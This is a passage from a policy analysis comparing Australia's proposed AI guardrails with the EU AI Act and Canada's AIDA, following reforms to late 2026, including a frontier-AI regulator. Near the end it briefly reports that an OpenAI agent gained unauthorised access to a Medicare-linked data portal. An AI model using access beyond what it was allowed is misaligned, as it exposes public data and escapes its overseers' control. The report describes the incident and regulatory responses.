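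Canada would also have covered every general-purpose system, but with a separate set of duties. These resembled the duties for high-impact systems, except that a developer would also have needed a qualified third party to assess its compliance before releasing a general-purpose system. The department listed five of the Canadian duties as examples but did not mention this one. *Analyzing AIDA 2.0* (Sookman, 2023) criticised the amendments for covering some general-purpose systems that the EU would not regulate, and for treating others much more strictly than the EU would.

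In the EU, providers of all GPAI models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, although providers of many open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. Only providers of the most capable models, those with systemic risk, must also carry out adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. Australia's guardrail 4 would have required adversarial testing from every GPAI developer, including a start-up with a modest language model.

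Two submissions objected to this lack of gradation. The University of Sydney's *USYD response to proposed mandatory AI standards* asked whether the guardrails would cover only the models or every system built on them. The university ran several chatbots and agents on GPAI models and did not consider these tools risky enough to need legislation. *Mandatory Guardrails*, a summary of the submission by the advocacy group Good Ancestors, supported strong duties for the leading developers but argued that one set of guardrails for every model, developer and deployer would over-regulate some, under-regulate others, or both. The department had already written that guardrails should fit a system's risks and asked whether a subset would be enough for some models, but it did not propose one.

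### Measuring a model by its training

If the guardrails did not cover every GPAI model, the government would need a way to identify the risky ones. The department suggested using the six principles, the advice of a scientific panel, or a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 "FLOPS".

Both numbers come from foreign rules and refer to the total floating-point operations used to train a model. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The EU Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 of these operations. The provider can dispute this, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. The US executive order required reports on models above 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold.

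The department's glossary, however, defines FLOPS as floating-point operations *per second*, a measure of a computer's speed. A computer that performs 10^18 operations per second would need about 116 days to reach a total of 10^25, and more than three years to reach 10^26. No existing computer comes close to 10^25 operations per second, so a law that used the glossary's definition would have covered no models.

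The amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do, and a less powerful model can still do widespread harm if enough businesses rely on it. In a 2023 compromise text, the Council of the European Union proposed two thresholds for systemic risk, one for training computing and one for the number of business users. The final Act kept the computing threshold as a presumption of systemic risk and made the number of business users one of several criteria for the Commission to consider.

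### Three ways to make the guardrails law

The department's first option was to write the guardrails into existing laws, one sector at a time. Businesses and regulators already know these laws, and the government could learn as it went. But some regulators might lack the money or expertise to act, and others might interpret the guardrails differently. Duties that apply before a product goes on sale would be possible only where a law already allows for them, as the law on medicines does. The department compared this option to the approach of Rishi Sunak's government in the United Kingdom.

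Under the second option, Parliament would define high-risk AI and the guardrails once, in a framework statute. The definitions would be consistent but would have no force until Parliament amended other laws to refer to them. Existing regulators would then enforce the guardrails with their existing powers. Many of those powers do not extend to developers, so this option might have left open one of the two gaps the department wanted to close.

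The third option, a single AI Act, would have bound developers directly and put an independent regulator in charge, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers. The department called this "more closely modelled on the Canadian approach" than on the EU's, because the Act would fit around existing law. A sector's own rules would take precedence where they met or exceeded the Act's standards. The department gave the example of medical devices, which the Therapeutic Goods Administration already regulates.

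As passed, the EU Act treated AI in many medical devices as high-risk and added its requirements to the assessment those devices already needed. An Australian manufacturer exempt at home would have had to meet these extra requirements before selling in Europe. Canada's exclusion for medical devices appears only in the health care class, so a device used to decide which patients to treat first might still have fallen under the class for prioritising services.

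The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission—AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024) recommended the single Act out of the three options. So did the consumer group CHOICE, which also wanted an AI Commissioner and a digital ombudsman. The Reserve Bank had no preference, but asked how each option would affect existing rules. Omaar's *Comments to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (2024), written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, recommended that the government define its objectives for each sector before imposing any guardrails.

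### Regulators and penalties

In the EU, national authorities supervise most AI systems, while the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models. Canada planned a single AI and Data Commissioner, who could have entered business premises, tested AI systems and, with reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, ordered an audit. The minister would have kept the power to order a company to withdraw a system.

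Canada's Commissioner would not have been independent, and Sookman criticised the amendments for this. The office would have been part of the minister's department, which also promotes the AI industry, and the minister would have taken over its functions if the post were empty. The Commissioner could, however, have refused a minister's request for an audit by giving written reasons. Australia's third option included an independent regulator, so the Australian department did not follow its Canadian model here.

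Canada's AIDA would also have left out federal institutions, which follow a separate directive on automated decisions, but it would have covered private companies that sold AI to the police or the courts. The EU Act applies to public authorities, and the Australian department expected its principles to cover government services too.

The EU AI Act sets maximum fines of €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. For large companies, the higher figure applies. Canada's bill also had two levels, which Media in Canada's *What's inside the new federal privacy regulations* gives as C$10 million or 3% of global revenue and C$25 million or 5%. The lower level covered failures such as not publishing a description of a system. The higher level covered serious offences, such as releasing an AI system to defraud the public, an example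 from Blakes' *Federal Government Proposes New Law* (2022). The EU Act and Canada's bill therefore used the same percentage, 3%, for ordinary breaches by large companies.

The Australian department proposed no penalty amounts. Under the first two options, whichever existing law applied would have set the penalty, so a bank and a hospital that broke the same guardrail could have faced quite different fines.

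## Would the rules have worked together?

The department wanted work done under one country's rules to count in another, but it did not explain how this would happen. At its weakest, interoperability means that the laws use similar concepts, so lawyers in Sydney and Paris both know roughly what a deployer is and which systems are high-risk. Shared technical standards go further. A company can write one set of internal procedures, for instance to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation, and use them in every market. Under legal recognition, the strongest form, a regulator accepts an assessment made under another country's law, so the company does not have to repeat it.

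### What the department offered

Most of Australia's proposed guardrails have counterparts in the EU AI Act or the amendments to Canada's AIDA, though the details often differ.

Australia's proposed guardrails were linked to international standards indirectly, through the Voluntary AI Safety Standard. The Australian government had written that standard to fit ISO/IEC 42001 and the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, and nine of the ten proposed guardrails were much the same as the voluntary ones. A company that already followed ISO/IEC 42001 would have had a head start in Australia, but less of one in Europe. Under Article 40 of the EU Act, following a standard creates a legal presumption of compliance only if it is a European standard that the Commission has listed in the Official Journal. European standards bodies set out to write their own standard for the Act's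 quality management duty, partly because ISO/IEC 42001 deals largely with risks to the organisation, while the Act deals with risks to people.

The department made no firm offer of legal recognition. It had not decided who would carry out the assessments under guardrail 10, so other countries had nothing yet to recognise. The EU and Australia had already accepted some of each other's product assessments since 1999, under an agreement that covers machinery and medical devices, among other goods. Article 39 of the EU Act allows assessment bodies in countries with such an agreement to check AI systems. Extending the agreement to AI would have taken negotiation, but Australia could have decided on its own to accept EU assessments.

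### Selling recruitment software in three markets

If all three plans were in force as they stood in September 2024, an Australian company's software for ranking job applicants would probably be high-risk under all three. The company could do some of the compliance work once but would have to repeat the rest in each market.

| Task | What the company could reuse | What it would have to repeat |
|---|---|---|
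| Classifying the software | Its description of the intended use | Checking two different lists and weighing Australia's six principles |
| Managing risks and designing human oversight | Most of the work | Adjustments for local law and local groups |
| Testing for bias | Methods and tools | The tests themselves, on data suited to each market |
| Technical documentation | Most of the content | Formatting and local additions |
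| Informing the public | Some of the text | An EU database entry, a Canadian plain-language description and an Australian accountability process |
| Showing conformity | The evidence | The EU declaration and marking, and the Australian assessment |
| Handling complaints and incidents | Internal procedures | Australian complaints, and reports to EU and Canadian authorities |

Providers would have to repeat bias testing for each market even if the three laws were identical. Software that is fair to applicants in Melbourne may undervalue German apprenticeships because its training data contained few of them. Article 10 of the EU Act therefore requires providers to account for the geographical setting where people will use the system.

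Legal recognition would have been of limited help to this company. Under Article 43 of the EU Act, providers of recruitment software carry out their own conformity assessment, without an outside body, so Australia could have recognised only the company's own declaration that it complied. If Australia had required an outside assessor, the company could have used its EU file as evidence but would still have needed the Australian assessment. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, whatever steps it has taken to comply at home.

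Australia's definition of a deployer would also have added work because it covers suppliers. The software company might have had to run a complaints process for rejected applicants on top of its duties as a developer.

The company could probably have reused most of its engineering and documentation, but would have had to repeat most of its dealings with regulators and the public. This would have reduced the work, but much less than if compliance in one country had counted as compliance in another. According to iTnews' *HR uses of AI may be classified "high-risk" in Australia*, a parliamentary inquiry wanted all employment uses, from recruitment to termination, to count as high-risk, which would have brought Australia closer to the EU and Canadian lists. But it also wanted to ban the use of AI for final decisions without any human oversight, so software that complied abroad might have needed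 changes in Australia.

### How closely to follow Europe

The Australian Information Industry Association wanted the assessments under guardrail 10 to align with those of the EU and Canada, and with ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework, arguing that this would cut costs and make it easier to operate globally. But it rejected a single AI Act like the EU's as heavy-handed and slow to adapt. It preferred a narrow version of the framework option, based on principles and outcomes, with the detail set out in technical standards.

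These positions are compatible, because a country can accept EU paperwork without copying the EU statute. A lighter domestic law also creates no extra work for exporters if the foreign law already includes all of its requirements. But a lighter Australian law would do little to protect people from products sold only in Australia.

The association gave two examples of problems it saw in the EU Act. The first was that the Act's definition of AI might cover the auto-sum function in Excel. This example is weak, because recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, and the Commission's guidelines of February 2025 exclude ordinary spreadsheet software. The second was the threshold of 10^25 operations, which the association thought would soon be obsolete. This is a better objection, although the threshold applies only to general-purpose models and the Commission can change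 it.

It also opposed mandatory outside audits, because AI auditors had no agreed professional standards or body to enforce them. For recruitment software, this would have matched the EU's rule, which doesn't require an outside audit. But a company that assesses its own product has an interest in passing it, and AI auditing is unlikely to become a profession until companies have to hire auditors.

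The Human Technology Institute wanted the definitions to align more closely. It recommended taking the definition of AI from a leading foreign law such as the EU Act, and warned that an entirely new definition of risk would make compliance harder for companies working in several countries. It preferred to base the definition of risk on international human rights law, whose terms courts and other bodies have interpreted for decades. The EU countries and Canada are parties to the main human rights treaties, so this would have given all three plans some common ground.

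Common ground of this kind would not have helped the software company much, because the EU requires it to compare its product with a list, and analysing treaties would not help with that. Although the institute favoured foreign definitions, its other recommendations would have added to the differences in duties. It proposed new guardrails on consulting stakeholders and on planning for the safe retirement of high-risk systems. It also wanted a rebuttable presumption that whoever is responsible for a decision made using AI is legally liable for its effects. The institute thought either a framework statute or a single AI Act could work if carefully drafted.

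The Law Council of Australia praised the paper as thoughtfully prepared and supported its preventive, risk-based approach, provided that the rules did not drive innovation offshore. Foreign companies might well stay away from a small market with unusual rules, which is an argument for aligning with other countries' rules. But copying a strict foreign law could also put them off, so the Law Council's condition does not settle how closely Australia should have followed the EU.

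In November 2024 a Senate committee supported the single AI Act. The Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) recommended defining high-risk uses by principles and adding a non-exhaustive list, which would explicitly include general-purpose models such as large language models. A list would have made Australian and European rules easier to compare, but including every large language model would have made them less alike, since the EU has separate rules for such models.

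### The case for existing law

Others doubted that Australia needed the guardrails. In their *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds, two senators from the conservative opposition, accepted that AI policy should protect cyber security, intellectual property and democratic institutions, but said this should not come at the expense of AI's economic opportunities.

The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, made the most influential version of this argument in an interim report of August 2025. It recommended pausing work on the mandatory guardrails until the government had finished reviewing existing law for gaps. Many harms involving AI are already illegal whatever technology causes them, it argued, so the government should write AI-specific rules only as a last resort. The commission estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over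 a decade, so unnecessary rules could be costly.

The commission had a point, because a company that discriminates against job applicants breaks the same law whether a manager or a computer ranks them. But applicants may never find out why the software rejected them, and discrimination law does not require the developer to test for discrimination beforehand. In 2024, the department had based its case for preventive duties on this kind of gap. Reviewing the gaps before legislating was reasonable, but a pause without a deadline could leave them open for years.

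Under the commission's approach, a company that already complies with the EU Act takes on no extra Australian AI duties, which is cheaper than any form of recognition. But following Australian law does not prepare a company that sells only in Australia for the EU's rules.

### What happened to the two models

Canada's bill failed first. On 6 January 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign, and the Governor General prorogued Parliament at his request. This ended every bill that had not passed, including Bill C-27, which contained AIDA and was still in committee. The House of Commons could have revived the bill in the next session, but on 23 March, the day before Parliament was due to return, the Governor General dissolved it for an election.

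The new government did not try to revive AIDA. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, said in June that he would put less emphasis on regulation and more on the economic benefits of AI. In September he appointed a task force to advise on a new national AI strategy.

Canada still has some provincial rules that apply to hiring software. Since 1 January 2026, Ontario has required employers with 25 or more employees to say in public job advertisements if they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants. Quebec's privacy law requires companies to tell people when a decision about them was fully automated. These duties fall mainly on the employers who use the software and have little in common with the federal scheme that Australia had used as a model.

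The EU kept its law but postponed much of it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, because the technical standards that companies needed were late and many countries were not ready to enforce the rules. The amending regulation of July 2026 delayed the duties by 16 months for Annex III uses, including recruitment, and by a year for AI in products covered by existing safety law.

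If Australia had copied the EU's dates into its own statute, it would have faced a difficult choice when Europe's standards ran late. It could have delayed too, leaving its people unprotected, or gone ahead and asked companies to comply without the standards that were supposed to make compliance easier. Aligning with another jurisdiction's law means depending on its preparations as well as its text. The delay does not show that the EU's duties were wrong, since the EU did not repeal them.

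By December 2026, the recruitment software company had to prepare for only one of the three comprehensive AI statutes it might have expected, and its main duties under that statute had not begun.

### Australia drops the guardrails

On 2 December 2025 the Australian government published its National AI Plan, which relied on existing law instead of the ten guardrails. The government reasoned that Australia already had strong laws that mostly applied regardless of technology, that regulators knew their own sectors best, and that it could fill particular gaps as it found them. A new AI Safety Institute, with about A$30 million in funding, would test advanced systems and advise those regulators.

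The plan did propose some legal work. Its safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources), lists reviews of how copyright, health care and medical device rules apply to AI. The government had also ruled out a copyright exception that would have let developers mine text and data freely. This approach resembles the 2024 option of amending laws one sector at a time, but without the common guardrails meant to keep the sectors consistent.

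Niusha Shafiabady, an academic at Australian Catholic University, told Reuters that the plan left serious gaps in accountability and democratic oversight. The plan did assign those gaps to particular regulators and reviews. But regulators can use only the powers they have, and in 2024 the department had said that many of those powers did not apply to developers.

The government tabled its reply to the Senate committee on 1 April 2026, more than a year after the committee called for a single AI Act. In that reply, the Australian Government (2026) compared AI to electricity and the internet and emphasised a transition that would make the country fairer and stronger.

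More ambitious plans followed in July, but they concerned different problems. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) described Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's speech of 15 July as a significant shift. The government promised to make a set of "Australian Standards for AI" law in early 2027. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*, these would require large data centres to pay for their own new power supply and grid connections, and to use water efficiently. Companies would also have to give artists control over any use of their work in training. Despite their name, these are not technical standards like ISO/IEC 42001.

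The government said it would be the first in the world to legislate such a framework and presented this as an advantage, whereas in 2024 it had promoted similarity to foreign law.

Five days after the speech, the government announced its consumer safety priorities. GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced* lists further privacy reform, work on AI in the workplace, and a "digital duty of care", which would require AI companies to build in safety and deal with potential harm in advance. The duty of care brings back the guardrails' preventive approach, but through online safety policy rather than a general AI law.

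### A regulator after the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent from OpenAI gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not learn of it until September. Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

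Parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August. Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026), in *From patchwork to playbook*, thought this could influence Australian regulation for years. The committee wrote to Albanese in October with early advice. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), it wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

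On 10 November Albanese announced a regulator and a law covering all companies operating in Australia that develop the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models. They would have to let outsiders evaluate their models, maintain security throughout development and deployment, and quickly report incidents to the government. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) added that the regulator could enforce significant penalties. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review it had commissioned after the breach. Two of them were to consider mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules.

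Several of these proposals draw on ideas from 2024. The regulator comes from the single AI Act option, outside evaluation builds on the testing in guardrail 4 and the assessment in guardrail 10, and the security duty resembles guardrail 3. But incident reporting to government is largely new to Australia's plans, though the EU Act and AIDA both included it. Guardrail 8 would not have required OpenAI to tell the government about the Medicare breach.

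The closest foreign equivalent to Australia's new plan is the EU's duties for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which also cover evaluation, security and serious incidents. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Canada's plan for compulsory third-party assessment would have gone further. A 2025 California law requires frontier model developers to report critical safety incidents. Australia's plan resembles all of these, but the government has presented it as a response to the breach, and the resemblance alone does not show that the government copied any of them.

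Even so, the new plan might fit with foreign law better than the guardrails would have. It would apply to a few large companies, and those that sell their most capable models in Europe already have similar duties there. They could probably reuse much of their security work and many of their model evaluations. They would still have to report incidents separately to Australia, because a report to the EU does not help the Australian government when one of its own portals has been breached.

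Australia is also working with the UK on common methods of testing AI systems. The UK Government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* describes an agreement under which the two countries' AI institutes will research new risks, exchange staff and develop best practice for evaluations. This could partly address the industry association's complaint that AI auditors have no agreed standards. The agreement does not oblige either country to accept the other's test results.

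The recruitment software company would gain little from this. The law announced in November would probably not apply to it unless it trains frontier models, although its model supplier might have to comply. Employers would not have to give rejected applicants the complaints process in guardrail 7, and nobody would have to assess the software before it was sold.

The joint committee's final report, published in November, made more than 40 recommendations, including an AI safety regulator, payment for creators whose work trains AI models, and earlier consultation with workers before employers introduce AI. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* summarised the committee's position as being that Australia should neither follow the bigger AI powers nor remain uninvolved. None of the recommendations had become law by 24 November.
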